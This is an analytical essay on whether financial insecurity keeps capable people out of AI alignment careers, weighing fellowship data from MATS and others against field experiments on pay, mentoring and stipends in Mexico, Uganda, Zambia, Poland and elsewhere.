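An Indian student who keeps her campus job and an American engineer who stays in his job to pay his mortgage might both have made good alignment researchers. Their absence harms the field only if insecurity deters some capable people, those people are on average no worse than the people who enter, nobody equally good takes their places, and the field could have employed them.

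Suppose the engineer turns down a fellowship and the next person on the waiting list does the work just as well. The engineer has given up a career he wanted, but the field has lost nothing. The field also loses nothing if he would have finished the fellowship and found that no organisation had anyone to supervise him.

### Who stays away

The Canadian and French reforms showed that career risk deters some people from starting businesses. In alignment, the evidence about money comes mostly from people who were trying to enter the field. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of trying to move into it from freelance web design. Marais treated paid work as a side project, rebuilt one organisation's website and redesigned part of another's for free, took courses, and followed the advice of two career services. This produced some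 promising leads but no paid contract.

Karen Maria Alston, who was attempting a similar move, asked in reply whether the system selects people who can "afford extended periods of uncertainty" over those who could contribute most. One of Alston's mentors was leaving the field because she had a family and needed an income. Marais answered that some such selection may be appropriate, since the field depends on a small number of donors. That is a fair point about temperament, because people who can't bear uncertainty would probably be unhappy in the work, but some people who can bear it still can't afford to go without a steady income.

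Some people move into AI safety despite family responsibilities. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the interview study of experienced professionals, at least three people had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three said they could afford the move but knew others who couldn't, and three had won transition grants or paid fellowships. Everyone interviewed had at least tried to make the move, so the study can't show how many people never tried because they couldn't afford to.

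Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* and found that most were under 30. AI researchers in general are also young. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 68 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed were 35 or younger, but only 9 per cent were under 26. Alignment researchers are probably younger still. This could be because the insecurity puts off people with mortgages, but the age difference could also arise because the field has grown quickly by recruiting students, or because the alignment survey found nearly all its respondents through a post on an online forum.

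The comparison with AI research is more useful for gender. Berg and colleagues put the ratio in alignment at about nine men to one woman, although a heading in the same article gives 84 per cent male, which is closer to five to one. Among the AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 85 per cent were men and 10 per cent women. Since the ratios in the two fields look similar, the particular insecurity of alignment careers can't explain much of the gender gap.

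The applicants are more mixed than the researchers. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four rounds ending in summer 2026. Over those rounds, women rose from 24 to 31 per cent of applicants who gave their gender, though about four in ten applicants did not give it. Across all four rounds, 8.2 per cent of the men and 7.8 per cent of the women met the mentors' standard. If insecurity had deterred women more than men, so that only the strongest women applied, we would expect the women's rate to be higher than the men's. It was not, but mentors who underrated women could have hidden the difference.

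Where people live can keep them out of the field even if they have savings. Several employers ask candidates to attend in-person work tests that last days, which is difficult for anyone who needs a visa or can't take leave. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Britain, and that the few open to applicants worldwide are for technical people. Marais wanted programmes that don't require moving away for months, as most parents of school-age children would.

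Screening adds to the effect of insecurity. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation were 12 percentage points more likely to reach a mentor's final list than those without one, while references from government, policy or other industries tended to go with worse results. A safety organisation's reference may reflect relevant experience. But people often get that experience by working for little or no pay, so an applicant with savings can get a reference that an equally able applicant without savings can't.

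Insecurity may keep out anxious people more than poor ones. Żurek suspects that people who devote their careers to reducing risk don't much like taking risks themselves. But Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers scored well above the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to worry, so many anxious people do enter the field. No published survey of the field seems to record savings or dependants. Asking people why they abandoned an application would probably reveal more than another survey of those who were hired.

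### Whether hardship selects for commitment

Some people would defend the hardship because someone who gives up a good salary to study alignment has shown that they care about it, and may be more likely to stay when results come slowly or an AI company offers three times the pay. In Spence's terms, accepting low pay is a signal that is easier for committed people to send than for everyone else. One reader of Marais's account had met people who feared that MATS trains very clever people who then build more powerful models at xAI.

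The difficulty is that it also costs people with savings less. Suppose that 1,000 people could do alignment research, that 300 of them care mainly about the problem, and that half of each group have savings. Under insecure conditions they enter at these invented rates:

| | With savings | Without savings |
|---|---|---|
| Care mainly about the problem | 60% | 20% |
| Care mainly about something else | 10% | 2% |

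The field gets 162 people, of whom 74 per cent care mainly about the problem, compared with 30 per cent of the 1,000. Hardship accounts for only two percentage points of that difference, and it keeps out 60 committed people. If the people without savings had the same security as the rest and entered at the same rates, the field would get 250 people, of whom 72 per cent would care mainly about the problem.

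Better conditions might also attract people who have savings but little interest in the problem. If 30 per cent of people who care mainly about something else entered the field, the committed share would drop to 46 per cent. So the argument depends on who responds when a job with a social purpose becomes more attractive, which economists have tested with real vacancies.

### Three experiments in public service

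In 2011 the Mexican government needed 350 community development agents to work in poor and often violent municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) randomly assigned 65 recruitment sites to advertise a wage of 5,000 pesos a month, about $500, and 41 to advertise 3,750. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and interest in public service. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* summarises the results.

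Applicants at the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test, or about three IQ points, and had earned 22 per cent more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service. That difference is small, but defenders of hardship would predict a lower score at these sites, not a higher one. However, applicants have a reason to exaggerate their compassion in an exam for a public job, and perhaps a stronger one when the job pays well.

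The researchers then made job offers at random among applicants who had passed an intelligence threshold. At the lower wage 43 per cent accepted, and the higher wage added 15 percentage points. Among those offered the lower wage, each extra ten kilometres between home and work cut acceptance by 2.7 points, while distance made almost no difference at the higher wage. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó and colleagues report no evidence that better pay attracted less motivated people. They didn't study job performance.

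Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, got a very different result in Uganda, where the development organisation BRAC was recruiting women to promote health in their villages. One experiment tested how 6,845 women saw the job when told different figures for its earnings, and another tested which of 4,863 potential candidates applied. According to a summary of the paper, advertising higher earnings attracted 36 per cent more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill a vacancy. But the women assumed that a better-paid job did less for the community, which discouraged the most public-spirited from applying. Deserranno found that more public-spirited women stayed longer and performed better. The difference in retention was 13 percentage points, according to the summary.

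The third experiment concerned career prospects instead of pay. In *Do-gooders and go-getters*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2016) worked with the Zambian government on a national campaign to recruit a new kind of health worker. Advertisements stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. Everyone hired had the same prospects, so later differences came from who had applied and whom the government chose.

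In the version published in 2020, the career advertisements attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average. But this was not true of the most talented applicants, whom the government hired. They were more able than the recruits from other districts and just as public-spirited, and they did more of the work. Child malnutrition fell by 25 per cent in the communities they served.

Two differences probably explain most of the disagreement. The Ugandan women inferred the job's purpose from its pay, but in Mexico both wages were high by local standards, so neither made the post look like voluntary work. Recruiters also had different amounts of choice. If higher pay helped BRAC fill its vacancies, it can't have had many candidates for each one, whereas the Zambian government could pick people with both ability and public spirit from a mixed group of applicants.

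Alignment fellowships are closer to the Zambian case, because they have many applicants and look for commitment directly. MATS tells applicants that it wants people who are "genuinely committed" and not just looking for a career in AI. It also scores applicants on their account of how research might reduce the risks. A randomly chosen applicant who reached a mentor's final list has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The score is only a modest predictor, but writing an essay is a much smaller burden on applicants than going six months without pay.

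The Ugandan result is still a warning for programmes that advertise large sums. A fellowship that pays $3,850 a week may strike some idealistic students as an ordinary industry job. An income guarantee that pays out only after a failed attempt shouldn't give that impression, though none of the three experiments varied job security. On the whole, the experiments give little reason to think that people who stay out for lack of money would be worse researchers, as long as someone selects among the applicants.

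### Whether someone as good takes the place

A good replacement is usually available for a junior place at a well-known fellowship. In summer 2026 MATS put 63 people on its waiting list, half the number it made offers to. Those 63 may well have been about as good as many of the people who got in. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with the ratings mentors later gave them. In three earlier rounds of 55 to 67 fellows each, the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. MATS concluded that fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants are largely guesswork.

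The comparison included only people who had already passed a demanding selection, so applications would probably predict mentors' ratings better if mentors could also rate people who had been turned down. But better prediction across that wider group would be little help in choosing between the last fellow admitted and the first person on the waiting list.

Adding more applicants of the same kind therefore changes little. Suppose more secure careers had brought MATS 10 per cent more applicants that summer, with the same distribution of ability as the rest. If ability follows a bell curve and mentors ranked applicants perfectly, the average fellow would have been about 0.04 standard deviations better. If applications explain a quarter of the variation in ability, the gain would have been about 0.02.

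This reasoning doesn't work for people with rare combinations of skills. Żurek describes the market for senior operational posts as made up of committed juniors and experienced people who don't share the mission. If insecurity deters a head of operations who has run a company of 200 people and also cares about alignment, there may be no equally good candidate waiting to replace them. The same is true of an exceptional researcher, if a few researchers would achieve far more than the rest.

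### The shortage of supervisors

John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that the field has too few supervisors. Organisations that want people who can already work alone rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues who have worked with the candidate. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also reports demand for people who can lead work independently.

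A simple formula shows what this does to the value of a newcomer. Let S be the number of seniors, J the number of juniors who want to work in the field, and k the number of juniors each senior can supervise. If a senior produces a and a supervised junior produces b, then

output = a × S + b × (J or k × S, whichever is smaller).

Suppose 100 seniors can each supervise three juniors, and 500 juniors want posts. If a junior produces one unit of output and a senior produces two, total output is 2 × 100 + 300 = 500. Adding fifty juniors doesn't change this, because nobody can supervise them. Adding one senior raises output to 505, because she produces two units herself and lets three more juniors work. Losing her reduces output as much as losing five juniors from their posts.

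The formula underestimates what juniors contribute in the long run. Today's juniors are the most likely supervisors of the 2030s, and some need very little guidance. The formula also overestimates what experienced outsiders can do at first. A software engineer with 15 years' experience can't supervise research on deceptive models in her first month, because she still has to learn which questions are worth asking. The interviewees called this judgement "research taste" and thought it was perhaps the hardest skill to teach.

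She could be useful much sooner building safeguards into the models that companies sell. According to the interviewees, this work takes years of industry experience, because a change that makes a model refuse harmful requests mustn't make it worse at coding or following instructions. AI companies mostly fill these posts from their own engineering staff. An engineer who is put off by fellowships and short grants could still get into this work by taking an ordinary job at such a company, which reduces the loss.

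AI tools seem to be increasing the value of experience. Interviewees told Teichman that senior engineers notice and correct poor design in AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite the code later. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. This fits Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which AI agents did the sort of work that fellows learn to do. But Teichman told a reader that nobody had formally checked how well the predictions in MATS's previous report, from 2024, had held up.

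There are limits besides supervision. Some large organisations had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't get the posts approved. Some fellows also go on to another fellowship, which delays finding out whether anyone will employ them. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, in either direction, and another 13 between GovAI and the ERA fellowship. This may be good training, but it means that counting fellowship places overstates how many newcomers the field can absorb.

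It is less clear whether the field has room for people like Marais. One reader pointed out that if organisations were desperate for generalists, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job, and compared the field to publishing, which is also very competitive. Żurek says that hundreds of people apply for such posts and almost none meet the organisation's expectations. Both could be right if employers want a small number of excellent people and describe this as a general shortage. In that case most of the generalists who give up are no loss to the field, but they have spent a good deal of time and money because employers told them there was a shortage.

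People who give up on finding a job may also contribute in other ways. Five of the 18 professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had focused on independent projects, and three more were considering it. Some had registered organisations or started consultancies. One interviewee worried that this would spread effort across many small ventures when promising existing ones needed help to grow.

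### Whether the field's ideas become narrower

An equally able replacement may still think differently from the person who stayed away. If insecurity and screening favour young computer scientists from a few countries, the field could fill every post and still overlook approaches that a sociologist or a 50-year-old safety engineer would have tried.

In the 2024 survey by Berg and colleagues, alignment researchers generally didn't believe that current research covered the plausible approaches well, and more than 55 per cent thought the field should draw on more disciplines. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and tests of what models can do, and least about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect the popular topics are popular because they offer quicker, more measurable and more prestigious results. Their company, AE Studio, works on neglected approaches, so it has an interest in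 that explanation.

Selection rules can favour familiar backgrounds even when nobody intends to exclude new ideas. For its empirical track in summer 2026, MATS calculated a score as

0.50 × relevance × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Relevance was 1 for research experience directly relevant to the applicant's chosen projects, 0.85 for a neighbouring subject and 0.6 for a distant one. If two applicants both score 8 out of 10 for technical execution and soft skills, one with 6 for research skills in a directly relevant subject ends up with 7.0, while one with 9 in a distant subject ends up with 6.7. A mentor with a twelve-week project may be right to prefer the first, but if every programme made the same choice, people from distant subjects would have trouble getting in anywhere.

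MATS doesn't seem to be shutting out theorists. It made offers to 5.2 per cent of applicants who chose its theory track, compared with 6.4 per cent for the empirical track. Varied backgrounds wouldn't guarantee varied ideas, since a neuroscientist who joins an interpretability project will probably do interpretability. Funding may affect the range of research more than who applies. Żurek estimates that well over half of charitable money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which doesn't fund certain groups of projects. Even a much more diverse set of researchers might work on much the same topics if they depended on the same funder.

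Comparing applicants' ideas would give better evidence than comparing their demographics. Fellowships could have reviewers sort the research interests of accepted, rejected and withdrawn applicants by topic, without knowing who was accepted. If the rejected and withdrawn applicants had proposed approaches that hardly any accepted fellow was pursuing, selection would be narrowing the range of research in the field, although some of those approaches might be missing because they are bad.

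A funder could separate the effects of insecurity from those of screening by randomly assigning researchers it had already decided to fund to either two years or six months of support. If those with two years took up more unusual problems, short grants would be narrowing the field's ideas even among researchers who had passed screening.

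## What fellowships and stipends change

A funder who wants to make alignment careers less risky will probably think first of fellowships, and either pay for more places or raise the stipend. These choices help different people. A fellowship provides an income, a mentor, a credential, contacts and a test of whether the work suits the fellow. Someone who badly needs a mentor but can already pay the rent may benefit more from an extra place than from a higher stipend.

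### Five benefits in one package

The income matters most to people without savings. A mentor can help almost any beginner by suggesting a question that fits into three months and spotting mistakes before they waste weeks of work. The credential helps with people, such as recruiters, who will never read the fellow's research but can see that a selective programme chose her. Contacts tell fellows about jobs and later recommend them, and alignment organisations rely heavily on recommendations when they hire. The test of fit can lead people out of the field as well as into it. A fellow who discovers after three months that she dislikes running experiments has lost much less than a doctoral student who discovers it in the third year.

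Some programmes offer only part of the package. A career-change grant provides income but little supervision, while SPAR provides a mentor but no stipend. ML4Good runs nine-day bootcamps, which are long enough to meet people and try the work but too short for a research project. Each costs about €30,000 for about 20 participants, or €1,500 a person. It would be hard to separate the effects of these benefits just by comparing what happens to participants afterwards, because people choose programmes to suit their circumstances. An engineer with a job may pick SPAR because it is part-time, and a graduate with no income may need a programme that pays.

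The table compares three programmes that offer all five.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program | Pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 4 months | 9 weeks |
| Stipend | $19,200 | About $67,000 | £6,000 to £8,000 |
| Other support | Housing and food | About $15,000 a month for computing | Meals, help with travel and accommodation |
| Extension | 6 to 12 months | None advertised | Up to 6 months |
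| Route to a job | About 100 mentors from many organisations | More than 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic | Introductions through mentors and alumni |

The Anthropic programme resembles a long, well-paid work trial. Mentors propose projects, fellows choose among them, and the company can watch each fellow work for four months before deciding whether to hire. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and doesn't require a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning. An able physicist whose CV means little to alignment organisations can therefore show them what she can do. But Anthropic might have hired some of these people anyway, and most fellows had to find their next job elsewhere.

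All three programmes pay people while they are trying to enter the field and stop soon afterwards. By the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, fellows felt that finding mentors and collaborators had become a smaller obstacle to an alignment career and funding a bigger one. The stipend had postponed their financial risk, and none of the three programmes supplements the income of people who fail to find a post.

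### What alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of those, 78 per cent were doing alignment work. That figure includes the 29 per cent of respondents who were working independently, so more than a third of those still doing alignment work had no employer. One person who had tried living on short grants found it too stressful to continue.

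Many of the roughly 157 people who had finished the four programmes didn't answer the survey. The true share doing alignment work could therefore have been anywhere from 36 per cent, if no non-respondents were doing it, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. People who have left a field probably answer its surveys less often, though MATS's later figure of 75 per cent for all its alumni before 2026 suggests that the survey's result was close.

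Thirty per cent of the respondents would have taken part without a stipend. In an earlier survey, the average alumnus would have accepted $2,160 a month, and MATS used the answers to justify cutting the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which paid for about 18 more fellows. When MATS asked some of the people who gave the lowest figures why, they mentioned savings, other funding, free housing and jobs they could return to. These people were protected from much of the career risk before they applied.

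Surveys of alumni miss people who stayed away because the stipend was too low. MATS acknowledged this at the time and had heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. Even among alumni, 70 per cent would not have taken part without a stipend.

In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 82 per cent described their fellow participants as either a significant or the most valuable part of the programme, and 72 per cent said the same of mentorship. Sixty-three per cent had met a research collaborator through the programme. When MATS asked how it had helped with job applications, 49 per cent mentioned better skills and 38 per cent mentioned a credential that employers could understand.

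A larger MATS survey of alumni in 2025 drew 123 replies. Better skills were the most common explanation for the program's effect on careers, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV had 30, professional contacts 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The last three, which all help employers find or trust a researcher, together had more than twice as many mentions as skills. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni were more likely to respond.

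Some people also lost something by taking part. One former machine learning engineer thought he would have improved his engineering skills more by staying in his old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another alumnus left feeling out of place in the field, but wondered whether finding that out had been useful. That person counts as a failure in a placement rate, although discovering the poor fit may have saved them years.

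For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships on LinkedIn. About 12 per cent had done another fellowship beforehand, and 11 per cent did one afterwards. Among MATS alumni, 7 per cent did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 20 per cent of alumni of ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. Clay provisionally estimated that 80 per cent of alumni still worked in AI safety, and that around 30 people worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

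Clay judged by eye who was working in AI safety. The dataset also omits anyone who left the fellowship off their profile, which people who have changed field may be more likely to do. The figures on repeat fellowships are hard to interpret because a second fellowship may give someone who needs six months rather than three the time to become good enough for a job, or it may be the only income available to someone no employer wants to hire.

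### Choosing people or changing them

High placement rates show that fellows tend to stay in the field, which could be because the programmes helped them or because the programmes chose people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose that a fellowship accepts 50 of 1,000 applicants. Two years later, 80 per cent of the fellows work in alignment, compared with 20 per cent of the people it turned down. Suppose also that 70 per cent of the fellows would have found such work without the fellowship. The gap is then

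80 − 20 = (80 − 70) + (70 − 20) = 10 + 50 percentage points.

The fellowship brought in five people, which accounts for 10 points of the gap. The other 50 points are a selection effect. An organiser can count the 80 per cent and the 20 per cent but can't observe the 70 per cent, because it describes what the same people would have done over the two years without the fellowship.

*Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (Athey and Palikot, 2026) measures both parts in a mentoring programme run by Dare IT, a Polish organisation that helps women move into technology jobs. The programme pairs each participant with an experienced woman in the industry for weekly sessions over four months. Each mentor normally picks one applicant. For the experiment, 151 mentors each picked two, and one of the two, chosen at random, got the place.

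In the monthly records, 52 per cent of the women who got a mentor eventually had a technology job, compared with 43 per cent of those whom a mentor had picked but who lost the draw, and 19 per cent of the applicants whom no mentor had picked. The mentors' choices account for 24 of the 33 points between participants and unpicked applicants, so comparing those two groups would overstate the effect of mentoring. Athey and Palikot's main estimate, which includes women who gave only the year in which they started a job, is 15 points rather than the remaining 9, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

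The mentoring made a difference, but organisers who relied on the simple comparison would have considerably overestimated it. The same could be true of alignment fellowships. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely be doing if it didn't exist. Twenty-four per cent said alignment research without a mentor, 13 per cent said alignment research with one, and 21 per cent said working for a technology company outside alignment.

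Organisers' estimates of a programme's impact can shrink considerably when they account for what participants would have done anyway. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 123 graduates of that year's course went on to work roughly full-time on AI safety, including 18 who were already doing so when it began. BlueDot, which ran the course, believes that 20 of the other 105, or about a fifth, would not be in the field without it, and that it helped the remaining 85 to have an impact sooner.

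AI Safety Camp, which puts beginners into research teams for a few weeks, paid Arb Research to estimate its impact. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb concluded that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. It also warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so some who seemed to have suddenly moved into the field may not have needed the camp.

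### An audit and a proposal

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety examined the published results of 17 training programmes, including MATS, the Anthropic fellowship, SPAR and BlueDot Impact. None had published a comparison with a control group or rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave the full cost of each outcome. Some of the highest placement rates appeared only in recruitment posts or appeals for donations.

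Thirty per cent of MATS alumni were willing to come unpaid. The auditor thought this was a sign that the programme might be reporting a selection effect as its own achievement, because people that keen would probably have entered alignment anyway. This is plausible, but people who didn't need the stipend may still have needed a mentor. Without one, they might have spent the year working alone on a poor question.

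Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Funders may therefore be better informed than the lack of published comparisons suggests, but applicants and other donors have little evidence to use. ML4Good responded by releasing an impact assessment prepared for a funding application. It included the survey's response rate, an attempt to adjust for non-respondents, and the full cost of each outcome. It had no comparison group either, but ML4Good plans to include one for its next cohort.

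The audit's main proposal was a near-miss comparison, in which programmes would use the numerical scores they already have to compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. The main outcome would be whether each person was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which researchers can usually find out from public profiles. Athey and Palikot used LinkedIn in the same way, and the people who classified the jobs didn't know who had got a mentor. A programme would need a legal basis for reusing applicants' data, but it wouldn't have to change its admissions or delay anything.

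### Objections to a near-miss study

Kidd's main objection was that MATS aims to get strong people into AI safety faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually. In the 2024 survey, 10 per cent of alumni thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent by one to six months. If powerful AI is only a few years away, six months of a good researcher's time matters. But researchers can measure speed as easily as entry, by recording when each person on either side of the cutoff first gets a job in the field.

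He also pointed out that mentors, who volunteer their time, choose the fellows and want only the best. This is a serious obstacle to a lottery among all good applicants, as is the lack of a single cutoff, since each MATS mentor ranks applicants separately. The Polish experiment suggests a way around this. Dare IT asked 160 mentors to name two applicants each and let chance decide between them. Only nine refused, because they didn't want to spend time choosing someone they might not get to work with. Leading alignment researchers may be more selective, but a mentor who can't decide between two applicants loses little by choosing at random.

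Another objection is that a few exceptional people may account for most of a programme's value. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good said that it runs bootcamps of 15 people mostly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 together. A near-miss comparison would not measure the programme's effect on those three. The auditor answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme might make the least difference to them.

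Neither side has evidence for its view of the top applicants. The answer also depends on whether selectors can recognise exceptional people in advance. The ML4Good selector had never seen anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted turn out to be among the best. But in an informal test LawrenceC published, of the two people who later seemed most promising, one had at first seemed only somewhat above average and the other below average. If that is common, some exceptional people will be close to the cutoff, and a near-miss study would include them.

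Small cohorts are the hardest problem to solve. Suppose that 65 per cent of near misses enter the field anyway and that the fellowship raises this to 80 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about

7.85 × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.15² ≈ 135

people on each side. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026. With 63 on each side, a study could reliably detect only an effect of about 21 points or more, and a formal regression discontinuity design would need considerably more people because it also has to estimate how outcomes vary with application scores. A small study that found nothing could easily lead a funder to close a useful programme. Pooling several years or several fellowships would help, though it would then be harder to tell which fellowship worked.

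Many of the people MATS turns down will do another fellowship or get into MATS the next time. In *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, MATS reports that 569 of its roughly 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. Comparing near misses with accepted applicants would then measure what MATS adds to a rejected applicant's next best option, which might be small even if fellowships as a whole matter a great deal.

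### Winning an early grant

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used review scores to compare recent doctoral graduates who fell just above and just below the funding threshold for a Dutch early-career research grant. Over the next eight years, those just above it won more than twice as much further research money, a difference of about €180,000. They found no evidence that the winners did better in later competitions because of work the first grant had made possible, and having won seems to have helped by itself.

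This supports the idea that a fellowship's credential has value apart from anything the fellow learns. A MATS fellow who did no better research than the first person on the waiting list may still look better to the next funder. That helps the fellow more than the field, because the money might otherwise have gone to an equally able researcher.

Part of the Dutch gap arose because rejected applicants applied less often for later grants. A near-miss study in alignment could have the same problem. If rejection by MATS discourages people who would otherwise have kept going, accepted applicants will look better by comparison, and the study will overstate what MATS adds to the field. Researchers could check for this by counting how many further applications people in both groups make.

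The US National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship partly separates money from recognition. NSF says it awards about 2,000 fellowships a year from nearly 14,000 applications. Some unsuccessful applicants get an honourable mention, which they can put on a CV but which carries no stipend. *It's an Honor Just to be Nominated* compares their early careers with those of the winners, who in 2015 received $34,000 a year for three years. MATS could likewise certify that the people on its waiting list had met its standard. This would cost almost nothing and would help rejected applicants whose main problem is that employers can't judge their ability.

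### What a higher stipend buys

The same American fellowship provides the best evidence on stipends. Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2009), in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, used records of more than 200,000 applicants between 1952 and 2004, when the stipend varied considerably relative to what graduates could earn elsewhere. When the stipend was 10 per cent higher, 8 to 10 per cent more people applied. The measured academic skill of the winners rose with the stipend and fell when the foundation made more awards.

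If MATS applicants responded in the same way, raising the stipend by 10 per cent would have brought in roughly 180 to 220 more applications in summer 2026. At the winter 2027 rate, the raise would cost about $240,000 for 126 fellows, and the same money could pay the stipends of about 12 more fellows. In 2023 money limited the number of places, and MATS reasonably chose more fellows over higher pay. Kidd now says strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. If nobody is available to supervise 12 more fellows, a higher stipend may be the better use of the money.

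Freeman and colleagues concluded that higher stipends could attract some potentially outstanding students who would otherwise choose other careers. They also found enough qualified applicants to increase the number of awards considerably without much loss of skill. The study was not an experiment, so the years with generous stipends may have differed in other ways. The award also covers three years of a degree that most applicants probably wanted anyway. A well-paid twelve-week fellowship won't reassure an engineer who is worried about the three years after it.

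The timing of financial support may matter as well as the amount. Field (2009) studied an experiment in which New York University's law school used a lottery to assign students one of two kinds of aid meant to encourage public interest law. Some students got a tuition waiver but had to pay the money back if they took better-paid work. Others borrowed for their tuition, and the school repaid the loans for as long as they stayed in public interest jobs. The two packages were worth the same. Graduates with the waiver were roughly a third more likely to start in public interest law, and students who learned the lottery result before enrolling were about twice as likely to enrol if they had won a waiver.

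Field attributed the difference to a dislike of being in debt. This matters to a funder thinking of insuring people against a failed attempt at alignment research, because insurance is also a promise to help later. The hypothetical cautious engineer, who calculated like an economist, valued insurance more than a flat payment of the same average cost. A real engineer may prefer $12,000 in the bank to a promise whose conditions might change, particularly after the FTX Future Fund failed to pay grants it had promised. The funder might do better to pay the money in advance and ask people who succeed to return it.

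### Money, training and introductions

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) came closest to separating the effects of money and guidance, using admission cutoffs at Start-Up Chile, a programme for new companies. All participants got cash and shared office space, and some also got business training. The researchers found no evidence that cash and space alone improved the companies' performance, but companies that also got the training did significantly better. These founders had already decided to start a company, so the result fits with Freeman and colleagues' finding. Money can change who applies even if it does little for those who get in.

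Dare IT's second programme, Challenges, helps separate the effect of contacts from the effect of evidence of skill. Over twelve weeks, and at a cost of about $15 a person, participants completed six online assignments that together made a finished piece of design or programming to show employers. Athey and Palikot assigned places at random and found that Challenges raised the share of women with a technology job a year later from 27 to 38 per cent. Mentoring increased participants' LinkedIn connections by 23 per cent, while Challenges had no detectable effect on the number of connections.

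The two programmes helped different women. Athey and Palikot estimated that Challenges raised technology employment by 28 points among women with less than five years' work experience and had no effect on the rest. Mentoring raised it by 20 points among the more experienced women and had no effect on the others. Mentoring also helped mothers much more than women without children (35 points compared with 7) and seemed to help women in small towns more than those in Warsaw. Each of these groups was small, so the exact figures could easily be wrong, but the pattern makes sense. People starting their careers have little to show an employer, whereas people who change career later have a record but may know nobody in the new industry.

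About half of mentoring's effect came from women waiting for a technology job instead of taking other work. In alignment, a mentor's encouragement may similarly keep a fellow applying for another six months. But the fellow has to be able to afford those months, so mentoring may help more when people also have an income.

The mentors' choices suggest that a programme's placement rate can be a poor measure of its effect. Mentors with management experience tended to pick women with weaker prospects. Of the women they picked, 38 per cent found technology jobs without a mentor, compared with 55 per cent of the women other mentors picked. Yet mentoring by managers raised employment by 26 percentage points, while mentoring by the others had no measurable effect. The managers may have had more useful contacts, or may have recognised people who needed help. An alignment fellowship that picks the applicants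 most certain to succeed will have an excellent placement rate but may do little to improve their chances.

These results come from a large industry that was hiring, and alignment has far fewer jobs. In alignment, a mentor's introduction is more likely to determine which of two people gets a job than to create a new job. The Polish women also had basic technical skills and wanted to change careers, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have never considered alignment.

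### Which part matters to whom

For most people who now apply to alignment fellowships, the mentor and the contacts probably matter more than the stipend. Many are young and keen, and a good number would have tried alignment research on their own, though they would probably have learned more slowly and found it harder to get noticed. A student with little work experience might get much of the same benefit from a cheap programme that ends in a piece of work employers can assess, provided someone qualified assesses it.

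The stipend is more likely to decide whether people apply if they have no savings. Such people probably make up a smaller share of current applicants than of those who might apply if the pay were higher or lasted longer, and surveys of alumni will keep missing those who never apply. A programme could learn more by randomly choosing which of two stipends to advertise to each university or professional group and recording who applies, as the Mexican government did with wages.

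Experienced engineers with families may need both contacts and money, and a twelve-week residential fellowship suits them least. With weekly mentoring over four months, as in Poland, far fewer of them would have to resign to meet people in the field and find out whether they like the work. The mentoring wouldn't replace their salary if they then left their jobs.

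## Degree credit, university courses and the right to return

A stipend pays people for the time they spend trying alignment research. Degree credit makes that time count towards a degree the student needs anyway, so she gives up only the course she would otherwise have taken. A right to return removes the penalty for returning if the attempt fails, though it doesn't make the attempt shorter or better paid.

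Students also give more time to courses that carry credit. The reading group described in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) lasts eight weeks and has no work outside its weekly meetings, presumably because its members have coursework to do. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026), a course for master's students in Germany, carries 6 credit points. A European credit point represents 25 to 30 hours of work, so the course should take 150 to 180 hours, roughly five times as long as a course from BlueDot Impact.

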